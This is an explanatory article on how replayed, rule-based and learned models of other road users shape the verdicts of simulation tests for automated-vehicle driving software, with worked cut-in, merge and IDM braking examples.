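# Data-driven and hand-specified models of road users in simulation tests of automated vehicles

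## Why a simulated test depends on how the other road users behave

An automated vehicle is a car that software drives for some or all of a journey. Before that software controls a car on a public road, its developers test it in simulation, where it drives a virtual vehicle through a computer model of a street. They do this mainly because fatal crashes are so rare that road mileage alone can hardly show whether a vehicle drives more safely than people do. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate, based on German accident statistics, that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to establish that a vehicle is about twice as good as human drivers. Simulation also lets engineers repeat one dangerous moment thousands of times without endangering anyone.

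In a simulation test, the automated vehicle whose software engineers are evaluating is the vehicle under test (papers often call it the "ego"). Any other car, cyclist or pedestrian in the simulation is a simulated road user (a "sim agent"), and a model chosen by engineers, rather than a person, determines how it moves. Whether a lane change in front of another car is dangerous depends on what that car does next. The same software can therefore pass a test with one model of road users and fail it with another.

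### The test loop

A simulated test starts with a map, the traffic signals, and the position and speed of every road user. Engineers often copy this scene from a recording that a sensor-equipped car made in real traffic. The planner, the part of the driving software that decides where the vehicle goes next, receives the current scene and chooses a movement. The simulator carries out that movement, moves every other road user forward by the same fraction of a second, and passes the updated scene back to the planner. This repeats for some seconds, and then a scoring program checks the result for collisions, departures from the road, lack of progress or harsh braking.

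Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, which describes a public benchmark of simulated road users, set the loop at ten steps a second for eight seconds. They write each step as a product, which in words comes to this:

P(next scene | past) = π(vehicle's next position | past) × q(everyone else's next positions | past)

The planner π supplies one of the two factors, and the traffic model q supplies the other. Replacing q therefore changes the probabilities of the resulting scenes, and with them the score, even when π stays the same.

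A rollout is one run of the loop from a given starting point. Many traffic models draw road users' movements at random from a range of likely ones, so two rollouts of the same scene can end differently. The benchmark requires 32 rollouts of each scene.

Such a test is closed-loop, meaning that every step feeds into the next, so a small error at the start can put the vehicle somewhere quite different five seconds later. In an open-loop test, nothing reacts to the output under evaluation. An evaluator measures the distance between the path that the planner proposes and the path that a human drove in a recording. Researchers score traffic models this way too. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report mounting evidence that open-loop accuracy is a poor predictor of how these models perform in closed-loop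 tests.

Simulators move the other road users in four ways. Log replay moves each one along its exact recorded path. A hand-specified model computes movements from rules or equations written by people, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an equation that gives a car's acceleration from its speed and the car ahead. A learned model, usually a neural network, is trained on recorded traffic. A hybrid model combines recordings with rules, physics, goals or rewards that people supply. According to Rahmani and colleagues, mainstream simulation tools still rely mostly on written rules or replay.

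*Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a traffic model as a function that takes the map and all road users' states so far and returns their next actions. Log replay is a special case in which the function depends only on time. A replay test is therefore closed-loop for the planner, whose earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does.

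### A cut-in that nobody recorded

Suppose a car records a drive on a road with two lanes in the same direction. It stays in its lane at 12 m/s (43 km/h) while another car comes up from behind in the neighbouring lane at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and passes it. Engineers load the scene into a simulator and let a new planner control the first car. The planner moves it into the neighbouring lane, still at 12 m/s, 12 m ahead of the faster car. The first car never changed lanes in the original drive, so the recording does not show how the driver behind would have reacted.

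The gap shrinks by 3 m every second. A driver who takes one second to react has 9 m left when the brakes come on, and must slow by 3 m/s before that gap closes. The constant braking required is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the distance, or 3² / (2 × 9) = 0.5 m/s². At that rate the cars reach the same speed just as their bumpers meet, so a real driver would brake a little harder. Keeping a 3 m gap takes 0.75 m/s². Both figures are well below ordinary braking for a red light. The manoeuvre is abrupt and may annoy the driver behind, but it harms nobody. It should pass a sound test, perhaps with a lower mark for courtesy.

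### False alarms and false passes

If the car behind does not react and holds its 15 m/s, it closes the 12 m gap in four seconds and the test ends in a crash. This is a false alarm, because the crash would not happen on the road. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the same error with a cautious planner. The planner brakes earlier than the human in the recording did, and the replayed car behind runs into it, which they call a "false positive collision".

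A false pass is the opposite error, in which the software passes in simulation but would fail on the road. If the gap in the example shrinks to 3 m, a driver who takes one second to react uses up the whole gap before braking. A simulated car with no reaction delay needs only 1.5 m/s² of braking to avoid contact, so the test records a clean run for a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash.

The same two errors arise when *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, detailed one. Spurious failures in the simplified simulator waste effort, but Sorokin and colleagues consider the failures it misses more critical. They measure both errors against the detailed simulator. When the comparison is with the road, the difference in severity is if anything larger, because a false pass puts a defect into traffic. False alarms can also do harm,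 because engineers who tune a planner to eliminate them may end up with one that hesitates to brake whenever a car is behind it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how many collisions depend on the traffic model. They ran four planners through 656 pairs of episodes. In one episode of each pair, the other cars replayed the recording. In the other, each car kept to its recorded path and speed until something blocked it, then braked according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Collisions that were not the fault of the vehicle under test occurred in 195 episodes under replay, but in only 9 when the other cars could brake. Nearly all the replay collisions were rear-end, and only 6% happened after the vehicle under test braked harder than 4 m/s², so an attentive driver would probably have avoided most of them.

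At-fault collisions rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic. Li and colleagues conclude in the abstract that replay under-counts them, but the confidence interval on the difference includes zero, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Their rule for assigning fault also has a weakness, because it clears any vehicle that a faster car hits from behind. In the cut-in example, it would rightly clear the harmless manoeuvre at 12 m, but it would also clear the reckless one at 3 m.

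In *Apollo World*, Baidu's World Model Team (2026) found a similar shift with the software that drives the company's robotaxis. Under replay, 92.32% of ordinary scenes ended without a collision, compared with 98.94% with learned road users that react. It is hard to say how much of that gain comes from removing false alarms, because the team's training penalised the simulated road users for colliding, and road users trained this way can also prevent crashes that a bad planner would otherwise cause. The team can set the same road users anywhere from conservative to aggressive. In an offline evaluation on dense interactions, the rate of collisions with the automated vehicle was 2.1% at the most conservative setting, 3.8% by default and 15.6% at the most aggressive.

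*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a small comparison between simulation and a physical car on a test track. The researchers made eight track runs of two tests that the vehicle had failed in simulation, and five of the runs were unsafe. The vehicle had passed another test in simulation with a minimum distance of 5.85 m, but on the track the minimum was 1.94 m. These differences reflect the whole simulator, including its model of the car, so they do not show how much the other road user's behaviour contributed.

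### Realism and validity

Montali and colleagues use "realism" to mean that simulated road users match the full distribution of recorded human behaviour. Validity is the extent to which a conclusion from a simulated test holds on the road. The distinction also applies to other parts of a simulator. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on simulated rain for testing a vehicle's perception, distinguishes between how closely the simulated rain resembles real rain and how closely the software's performance matches in the two. It concludes from earlier studies that resemblance alone is not enough for reliable test conclusions.

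For a simulated test to give a valid verdict, its traffic should meet three requirements. Speeds, gaps and accelerations should occur about as often as they do on the road; otherwise the planner encounters unrealistic opportunities. The simulated road users should also react plausibly to actions that are not in the recorded data. Finally, tests that use the traffic should give the right verdict, or at least rank competing planners correctly.

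Simulated traffic can score well on statistical measures and still react badly to other vehicles. Log replay reproduces the recorded paths with zero error, but Peng and colleagues call it a poor choice because the replayed road users do not react. Learned models can have the same fault, though it is less visible. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) gives an example using the learned model TrafficBots V1.5. When the model controlled every road user, including the automated vehicle, that vehicle drove through a junction without slowing, and nothing went wrong. When the vehicle instead followed its recorded path, stopping for a yellow light, the car behind did not react and ran into it. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a well-calibrated driver model may produce human-like trajectories and still fail to interact properly.

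Rahmani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the data. Passive recordings show what people did in the circumstances that arose, but they do not directly show what people would have done if the vehicle had behaved differently, which is the information a test requires. The researchers treat statistical fidelity and "counterfactual validity", their term for plausible reactions to arbitrary actions by the vehicle under test, as separate objectives that may require different models and measurements.

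Peng and colleagues distinguish estimating how well one planner performs from selecting the best of several candidates. A simulator that added the same number of false alarms to every planner's record would make every score wrong but leave the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues found the same ranking of four planners under both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. If false alarms fall mainly on planners that brake early, the ranking becomes less accurate too. Peng and colleagues built a test of how well simulators rank planners, using 64 planners of varying quality. They took each planner's "true" performance from runs against replayed traffic, so agreement with their ranking is weak evidence that a simulator would rank planners correctly for real roads.

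A simulated test can give the right verdict even if its model of other road users is imperfect. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model needs to be accurate in the aspects of behaviour that most affect the outcome, and that identifying these aspects is itself a research question. In the cut-in at 12 m, a driver who reacts after two seconds instead of one still needs only 0.75 m/s² of braking to avoid contact, so a rough estimate of reaction time is enough for the right verdict. At 3 m, reaction time decides the outcome. The model should also include human lapses, because they affect the outcome too. Markkula and Dogar point out that a simulated lead car that never reacts late or brakes excessively is safer to drive behind than a person.

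### Simulated traffic and reference drivers

Safety work uses models of human driving both to move the simulated traffic and to judge the tested vehicle, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving* (Cornelisse, 2025) distinguishes the simulated road user, which is similar to a non-player character in a game, from the performance benchmark, which helps to answer whether a driver could reasonably have avoided a given collision. This benchmark is a reference driver, a model of how a careful human would have performed in the tested vehicle's place. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses the idea when it requires a vehicle to perform at least as well as a "careful and competent" human driver.

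In the cut-in scene, the simulated road user drives the car behind. A reference driver would instead control the vehicle under test, to show whether a careful person would have ended up in the same trouble. Wang and colleagues want reference drivers modelled on skilled ones, and mention a Japanese model whose parameters come from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. For simulated traffic, they want aggressive, defensive and error-prone drivers as well. If engineers used only reference drivers as traffic, the simulated drivers would be better than real ones, and some vehicles would pass tests they should fail.

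### Too aggressive, too accommodating

According to Montali and colleagues, the two oldest kinds of traffic model err in different ways. Replayed road users "heavily overestimate the aggressiveness of real actors", because they never leave their recorded route whatever the vehicle under test does. Road users that follow rules such as the IDM are "overly accommodating and reactive". Liu, Zhao and Sun (2024) make the same criticism of rule-following road users in *Towards Interactive Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. They argue that these road users are so cautious that the high-risk situations a test needs do not arise.

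If the account is right, replay should produce mainly false alarms and hand-specified models mainly false passes, with good learned models somewhere in between. For the cut-in at 12 m, it predicts a crash with the replayed car and a smooth merge with the rule-following one. Montali and colleagues offer the account as motivation for their benchmark and report no experiment to support it, so it remains a hypothesis. There are also reasons to expect exceptions. A recorded driver who slowed to let somebody in will slow at the same second in every replay, however badly the new planner behaves, and that can produce a false pass. How readily a rule-following car makes room for others depends on the parameters its engineers chose.

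## Replaying recorded trajectories

Log replay is the simplest way to move simulated road users, because nobody has to work out why people drive as they do. In their review *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024) report that most simulation environments that accept real-world recordings use log replay.

### From sensor readings to tracks

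Most recordings come from a car with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe nuPlan, a large public dataset with its own simulator. Their staff drove all 1,282 hours manually, in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, so that planners trained on the data would not imitate another automated system's driving.

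The sensors record only points and pixels, and software has to find the road users in them. A neural network draws a box around each object, a tracker links the boxes over time into a track, and another network corrects each vehicle's position, heading, size and speed. All this happens after the drive, so the tracker can use later frames to work out where a car was earlier. The team infers that a traffic light was green if cars were crossing the junction in the direction it controls, and red if they were slowing or standing in front of it.

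Drones can also record traffic from above. A drone captures every road user in its field of view, including those a lorry would hide from a car's sensors, but it covers only one place. The drone dataset highD holds 16.5 hours of German motorway traffic at 25 positions a second, while nuPlan and most other datasets store ten a second.

Recorded tracks need filtering before a test. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that scores planners against replayed traffic, uses 120 hours of nuPlan data at two frames a second and interpolates the bounding boxes to ten. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues drop frames as too easy if a vehicle that holds its speed and heading would score above 80 out of 100. They also drop frames in which the human driver scores below 80, usually because a faulty box makes the human appear to hit something. This second filter also removes scenes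 in which the human did drive badly. Filtering cut the average score of the constant-speed vehicle from 78.7 to 22.4 and raised the human score from 90.9 to 94.9.

nuPlan's tracks still contain some errors. When *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replayed them, 2.25% of road users overlapped another at each step. Real road users do not collide that often, so most of the overlaps must come from bounding boxes that are too large or slightly misplaced.

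### What a recording preserves

Within those errors, replay reproduces the paths, speeds, gaps and hesitations of real drivers. It also captures situations an engineer might not think of. The nuPlan recordings include double parking in Boston, local customs in Pittsburgh about who turns left first, and crowded casino entrances in Las Vegas. The team left out night driving and heavy rain because they would have degraded its tracks.

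Replay is especially useful for pedestrians and cyclists. Even when nuPlan's cars react to the vehicle under test, its pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The alternatives can be poor. Li and colleagues tried pedestrians that obey a standard formula that treats people as particles attracting and repelling one another. When the vehicle changed its behaviour, these pedestrians collided with it in 10 to 23% of trials. Pedestrians scripted to start walking on a trigger did so even when the vehicle was on a parallel road. A replayed pedestrian at least walks where and when a real person did, although it does not react to the vehicle under test.

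### Pose divergence

Pose divergence is the growing difference in pose (position and heading) between the vehicle under test in simulation and the recorded vehicle at the same moment. A planner that drives 1 m/s slower than the recorded driver is 4 m behind after four seconds and 15 m behind after fifteen. If it instead accelerates by 0.5 m/s² less, it is 4 m behind after four seconds and 56 m behind after fifteen.

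Even a small divergence can spoil a test. In the cut-in scene, the vehicle under test is only one lane's width, about 3.5 m, from where the recorded vehicle was, which is enough to cause the false alarm after four seconds.

Replay also causes false alarms at junctions. *How autonomous vehicle simulation works*, an explainer, takes an example from a lecture by the Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov. In the real drive, another driver pulled out after seeing that the automated vehicle had safely passed. In simulation, the automated vehicle drove more slowly, so it was still approaching when the replayed car pulled out, and the two collided.

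Replay can also produce a false pass, when a recorded driver yields to a vehicle that is no longer there. Suppose the recorded vehicle joined a main road from a slip road, and a driver 45 m short of the merging point slowed from 15 to 10 m/s to make room. In the test, a new planner's vehicle arrives later than the recorded one did, reaching the merging point after three seconds, also at 10 m/s. By then the replayed car has covered 30 m (treating its slowing as immediate), so it is 15 m behind at the same speed and the merge appears safe. On the road, a driver with nobody to let in might well have stayed at 15 m/s and reached the merging point at the same moment as the planner's vehicle. This error is harder to notice than a false alarm, because the test produces no collision for an engineer to investigate.

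Zhang and colleagues tested replay in 2,636 scenes built from nuPlan, in which the vehicle under test departs from its recorded trajectory by turning a different way, shifting sideways or changing speed. Under replay, the vehicle collided with another road user in 83.46% of the scenes. An average of 0.98 road users per scene were at fault for hitting it, compared with 0.14 for the best learned models. The researchers deliberately chose manoeuvres that conflict with the recorded traffic, so the 83% does not estimate how often replay fails in ordinary testing. However, the comparison with learned models shows that most of the crashes were avoidable.

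Pose divergence also affects the planner's camera input. If the simulated vehicle turns a corner earlier than the recorded one did, the recording does not show the street beyond. Some simulators therefore reconstruct the scene in 3D and render new camera images from it. Li and colleagues tested how far from the recorded path such images remain reliable by checking whether a planner still detected the objects in them. The limit was 3 m to the side of the path for one planner and 2 m for another.

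### Counting only at-fault collisions

The easiest fix is to leave the traffic unchanged and count only at-fault collisions against the planner. Dauner and colleagues assign fault to the vehicle under test in three cases: it hits something stationary, it hits anything with its front, or something hits its side while it is in a junction or straddling lanes. An at-fault collision with a road user reduces the score for the scene to zero, and one with a static object such as a traffic cone halves it.

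This rule removes rear-end false alarms such as the one in the cut-in scene, but it does not help with Anguelov's example. There the vehicle under test either hits the replayed car with its front or is hit in the side at a junction, and the rule assigns it the fault in both cases. It is also found at fault when it hits a replayed pedestrian who crossed just behind the recorded vehicle, because a vehicle slower than the recorded one arrives as the pedestrian steps out. Filtering by fault therefore works mainly for following cars and much less well for crossing traffic.

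The fault rule also excuses real mistakes, such as the reckless cut-in at 3 m. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that its score therefore gives little weight to what happens behind the vehicle. A planner that used only front-facing cameras scored 83.8, compared with 84.0 for one with cameras on all sides, and the benchmark's developers suspect that the fault rule explains the small difference. A filter also can't recover the rest of the run, because once a replayed car has driven into the vehicle under test, nobody can tell what the planner would have done next.

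### Keeping the horizon short

*NAVSIM* limits divergence by stopping early. The planner receives real sensor data from one moment of a recording and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator drives the vehicle along that path while everyone else follows the recording. Since the planner never gets a second look, the simulator needs no artificial camera images. Each scene receives a score between 0 and 1:

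score = (no at-fault collision × stays on the drivable area) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Time to collision is the time left before contact if the vehicle keeps its current speed and heading. Here it counts as 1 if it stays above 0.9 seconds and as 0 otherwise. The score improves on measuring the distance to the human's path, which penalises a safe manoeuvre for differing from that path.

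To see whether four seconds are enough, the developers compared the scores of 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners with their results in 15-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan. The developers' score agreed with the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. The agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop runs to four seconds, and also when they lengthened the horizon of their score from two seconds to eight. A short horizon thus limits divergence but misses some of what distinguishes good planners from bad ones. The closed-loop runs also used replayed traffic, so part of the agreement may come from shared errors. Replacing that traffic with cars that follow the IDM made little difference, which somewhat eases this concern.

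*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) made the comparison with a different simulator, using published results. Across eight driving systems, *NAVSIM* scores correlated strongly and positively with scores on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, but some systems ranked differently on the two. Among seven systems, distance from the human path did not correlate with Bench2Drive scores. With so few systems, either result could change when more are added.

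A four-second test ends too soon to show whether a planner that has drifted half a metre off course will correct itself or drift further.

### Pseudo-simulation

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing the planner again from positions it might have drifted to. The method, which underlies the second version of NAVSIM, begins with a four-second test like the first version's, except that the other cars follow the IDM instead of the recording. Pedestrians still follow the recording.

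A second stage starts from a set of alternative positions around the place where the human driver was after four seconds. The positions lie 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on either side, and 5 m apart along the road. For each one, the team prepares camera images in advance from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The planner drives another four seconds from every position, and the starts closest to where it ended the first stage count most:

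final score = s₁ × Σ ŵᵢ s₂ᵢ, where ŵᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here s₁ is the score from the first stage, s₂ᵢ is the score from alternative start i, and dᵢ is the distance between that start and the planner's own endpoint. The weights ŵᵢ add up to one. With the default σ² of 0.1, and distances in metres, a start 0.5 m away has a raw weight of 0.29 and one 1 m away has 0.007. Nearly all the weight therefore falls on the closest start. The starts are 5 m apart along the road, so the closest one can be 2.5 m from where the planner finished.

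The researchers compared the two-stage score with nuPlan's eight-second closed-loop score for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89 (R² = 0.8), against 0.83 (R² = 0.7) for a single stage. The two-stage test called the planner an average of 13 times per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop run. These planners received exact positions from the simulator, so the comparison did not involve the artificial images. A separate check with a camera-based planner suggests that the images are good enough. The planner's score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0 when artificial images replaced real ones at the original position, but it fell to 44.2 when the planner started from the alternative positions. The original NAVSIM could not detect this weakness off the recorded path.

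Cao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 with another simulator, but this is not evidence about driving on real roads, and they do not claim that it is. Their simulated cars keep strictly to the centre of the lane. The scoring also ignores any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene. This removes false alarms caused by bad labels but can leave real errors uncounted.

### Switching from replay to a model

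Another repair is to replay the recording until it no longer applies and then switch to a behaviour model. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, call this "adaptive replay-to-sim". The vehicle under test takes the place of one recorded vehicle, and a monitoring program tracks how far it differs from that vehicle. Once the difference exceeds a threshold, behaviour models take control of the surrounding road users. Engineers can also rewind to a moment before the switch and run the scene again with different behaviour, such as more aggressive drivers. A patent application first filed in 2018, *Using Divergence to Conduct Log-Based Simulations* (2021, available from the European Patent Office), already describes comparing the simulated vehicle with the logged one during a run.

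The threshold is hard to choose. In the cut-in scene, the two vehicles are never more than about 3.5 m apart, so a 5 m threshold would not trigger the switch and the false crash would still happen. On an empty road, a difference of 50 m would trigger the switch but change nothing. Switching late also makes the crash harder to avoid. If a simulated driver with a one-second reaction time takes control two seconds after the cut-in, it must brake at 1.5 m/s² to avoid contact, three times as hard as with an immediate switch. If it takes control after two and a half seconds, it must brake at 3 m/s², and after three seconds it cannot avoid the crash.

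Other designs base the switch on the road users instead of the distance. The hybrid simulator in *How autonomous vehicle simulation works* replaces only the road users that could interact with the vehicle under test and replays the rest. In Li and colleagues' simulator, cars depart from the recording only to brake for something in their way, then return to its timetable. This design does not prevent the false pass on the slip road, because nothing blocks the car that slowed for an absent vehicle, so it still slows on schedule. After any switch, the result also depends on the behaviour model, whose validity Weber and colleagues describe as crucial.

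### When replay is adequate

As Zhang and colleagues point out, replay is the most accurate traffic available when the planner repeats the recorded drive. It stays accurate however long the run lasts. Engineers use this case to check the simulator itself. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* recommends re-running stretches of a log in which the safety driver did not take over, and confirming that the simulated vehicle ends up close to its recorded position.

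Replay is also used in training. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a planner that learns by trial and error, with rewards for staying close to a human driver's path. The developers replay the recorded traffic unchanged because the human's path would no longer fit the traffic around it if the other cars reacted to the planner.

When the planner departs from the recording, the length of the run and the size of the divergence matter less than how close other road users are. A vehicle alone on its road can be 50 m from its recorded position after a minute without invalidating the test. In close traffic, even a four-second run can be too long. If a car follows 10 m behind at the same speed and the vehicle under test brakes at 3 m/s² where the recorded driver did not, the replayed car hits it after 2.6 seconds.

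A sensible check is to compare each neighbour's situation in the simulation with its situation in the recording. If a neighbour has gained or lost a vehicle ahead, or has a much smaller gap, its driver would probably have driven differently, and the replay is no longer evidence from that moment. The cut-in fails this check as soon as the vehicle under test changes lane, and the slip-road merge fails it when the planner does not arrive on time. *NAVSIM*'s results suggest that replay can still separate good planners from bad ones when results are averaged over thousands of short scenes. But judging a single merge, junction or crossing where people negotiate who goes first requires simulated road users that can react.

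## Driving rules written by engineers

Road users that follow a hand-specified model can react. Traffic researchers began writing such models in the 1950s to study congestion. Benchmarks for driving software typically use a later one, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce jams on German motorways. They restricted it to a single lane with no vehicles cutting in.

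### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM needs three measurements: the car's speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead. The acceleration is

a = a_max [1 − (v/v0)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s0 + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max·b))

On an empty road the gap s is so large that the last term in the bracket is negligible. The car pulls away from a standstill at its maximum acceleration a_max, and accelerates less and less as it approaches its desired speed v0. The exponent 4 determines how late the acceleration fades. With an exponent of 1 it would fade steadily from the start, and with a very large one the car would accelerate fully until it reached v0. Treiber and colleagues considered behavior between these two extremes most realistic.

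The last term compares the actual gap with a desired gap s\*, which has three parts. The first, s0, is the distance a driver leaves to the car ahead in a standing queue. The second, vT, is the distance the car covers in the driver's preferred time gap T. The third grows with the closing speed, so a car approaching a slower one starts braking early. This part also contains b, the braking the driver finds comfortable.

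The square makes the braking gentle in easy situations and strong in difficult ones. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle, constant braking of v²/2s would just avoid contact. Treiber and colleagues show that the IDM brakes at roughly the square of that value, divided by b. With b at 2 m/s², a driver who needs to brake at 1 m/s² starts at 0.5 and brakes harder later, while a driver who needs 4 m/s² starts at 8. This overreaction quickly brings the situation back under control and keeps the model free of collisions.

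### Thirteen metres per second squared

In the cut-in scene, a car travelling at 15 m/s suddenly has another car 12 m ahead of it, travelling at 12 m/s. Plausible settings for a town are a_max = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s0 = 2 m and v0 = 20 m/s. They give

s\* = 2 + 22.5 + 13.0 = 37.5 m

a = 1.5 × [1 − 0.32 − (37.5/12)²] ≈ −13.6 m/s²

Ordinary tyres on a dry road allow braking of perhaps 8 to 10 m/s², and braking of 0.5 m/s² would have avoided contact. The closing speed only partly explains why the IDM brakes so hard. Even if both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, so that the gap was not shrinking, the IDM would brake at 5.2 m/s² because 12 m is less than half the desired gap.

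Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, trace the problem to a worst-case assumption. The braking term protects the car even if the driver ahead makes an emergency stop. Real drivers assume that nobody will do so without a reason, so many follow at less than one second. The assumption does little harm in single-lane traffic, where the gap changes gradually, but it does more when a lane change suddenly shortens the gap, which can be halved.

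Simulators deal with this by capping the braking. Kesting and colleagues set the limit at 8 m/s², and their IDM car reached it when another car merged 10 m ahead, with both travelling at 80 km/h. They also propose an extended model with a second calculation, which assumes that the car ahead will keep its present acceleration. If this calculation gives only mild braking, the car brakes at about the comfortable rate. In the 80 km/h example its braking stayed within 2 m/s², and in the cut-in scene the formula gives about 2.5 m/s².

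Capping the IDM's braking does not fix the test by itself. The IDM has no reaction time, so the capped car matches speeds within 0.6 m, and the reckless cut-in at 3 m still wrongly passes. A check on how hard other drivers had to brake would fail that cut-in, but it would also fail the harmless one at 12 m. Engineers can imitate a reaction time by updating the acceleration less often.

### Changing lanes

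The IDM controls only speed, so a simulated car needs another rule to decide when to change lanes. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) explain a common one, MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes"), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. For every possible lane change, MOBIL runs the car-following model twice, once with every car in its present lane and once with the car in the new lane, and compares the accelerations.

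The safety condition comes first. The car may move only if the driver behind it in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a limit of about 4 m/s². The incentive condition then weighs what the driver gains against what others lose:

(ã_c − a_c) + p [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa

Here a is the acceleration without the lane change and ã the acceleration with it. The subscript c stands for the car itself, n for the new follower and o for the old one. The threshold Δa prevents changes that bring almost no benefit. The politeness factor p sets how much weight the driver gives to other drivers' losses. A driver with p = 0 ignores them, and *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) notes that a negative p produces aggressive driving. For countries where drivers must keep to the right, engineers add a bias in favour of the right-hand lane.

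Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 30 m behind a lorry travelling at 12 m/s. The next lane is empty except for a second car, 30 m back at 18 m/s, and no one is behind the first car in its own lane. With the IDM settings above, changing lane raises the first car's acceleration by 2.3 m/s² and lowers the second car's by 3.3 m/s². The second car would have to brake at 2.8 m/s², so the move is safe. The first car changes lane if p is 0 or 0.5, but stays behind the lorry if p is 1.

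MOBIL inherits the overreactions of the car-following model that supplies its accelerations. At the speeds of the cut-in scene, the IDM brakes harder than 4 m/s² whenever the gap is shorter than 20.5 m. A simulated driver who follows MOBIL would therefore never cut in 12 m ahead of the vehicle under test, although people do. This supports Liu, Zhao and Sun's complaint that rule-following traffic avoids the risky situations a test needs. An engineer can raise the 4 m/s² limit, but then has to decide how inconsiderate the simulated drivers should be.

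### Lights and junctions

A car-following model needs little added to handle red lights. The simulator places an invisible stationary car at the stop line, and the model brakes for it. At amber, Kesting and colleagues, in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, let the simulated driver stop if the necessary braking stays within a safe limit. In their example, a car is 50 m from the light at 50 km/h, and the IDM calculates initial braking of 3.6 m/s². The car stops if the limit is 4 m/s² but drives on if it is 2 m/s².

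Where there are no lights, a driver on a minor road must judge whether the gap in the main-road traffic is long enough. A simulator can model this decision with the same comparison of accelerations, in which the car may enter if nobody on the main road would have to brake too hard. A car-following model by itself doesn't include right-of-way rules, so the simulator must first use the map to determine who has priority.

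### How SUMO combines the rules

SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is an open-source traffic simulator that combines three such modules, one each for following, lane changing and junctions. Its default following rule, the Krauss model, calculates the highest speed at which a car could still brake comfortably behind the one ahead. A random element, called dawdling, keeps drivers from always using their full acceleration. The junction module applies priority rules, checks whether gaps are large enough and keeps cars from blocking the junction.

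Erdmann's *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* describes what happens to each vehicle in every time step. The program first works out which lanes continue along the vehicle's route. It then calculates a safe speed for staying in lane, taking into account any requests from neighbouring vehicles in the previous step. The lane-changing module then selects left, right or neither. If there is room, the vehicle moves over. If there isn't, it may slow down or send a request to slow down to the vehicle in its way, which stands in for a driver noticing an indicator.

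A vehicle in SUMO changes lane for four reasons, in order of priority: to reach a lane that continues its route, to make room for another vehicle, to overtake, and to return to the right-hand lane as German law requires. The first reason becomes urgent at a distance equal to the vehicle's speed times the number of lanes to cross times 10 seconds, or 20 seconds for a move to the right, with an allowance for traffic in the way. For a car at 15 m/s that must move one lane left, the distance is 150 m.

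Many of these numbers do not come from measurements of drivers. Erdmann revised the module because simulated motorways jammed where real ones flowed, and chose some distances because they prevented deadlock, which arises when two cars at the end of their lanes each need the other's lane. SUMO does not let cars reverse, so after a while it removes one and reinserts it elsewhere. A few encounters with such cars are enough to make a planner's test results meaningless. Tests of driving software depend on how individual vehicles interact, and rules that keep a city's traffic flowing at the right rate can still produce odd behaviour between two vehicles.

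Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, loaded recorded Waymo scenes into SUMO and found situations that it does not handle. Cars that had stopped slightly beyond the line at a red light would have driven into the junction, cars parked at the kerb would have set off at once, and cars in driveways had no place on SUMO's map. Liang added a special command for each case. The recordings also did not include the vehicles' destinations, so a search program chose routes, favouring main roads. The resulting traffic scored 0.653 on the Waymo benchmark's realism scale of 0 to 1.

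### Scripted scenarios

Traffic that follows general rules may take hours to produce the event an engineer wants to test. A scripted scenario produces it on demand by pairing a trigger with an action. For example, when the vehicle under test is 12 m behind a simulated car, that car moves into the test vehicle's lane within two seconds. OpenSCENARIO, a standard format from an industry association, lets different simulators read the same script.

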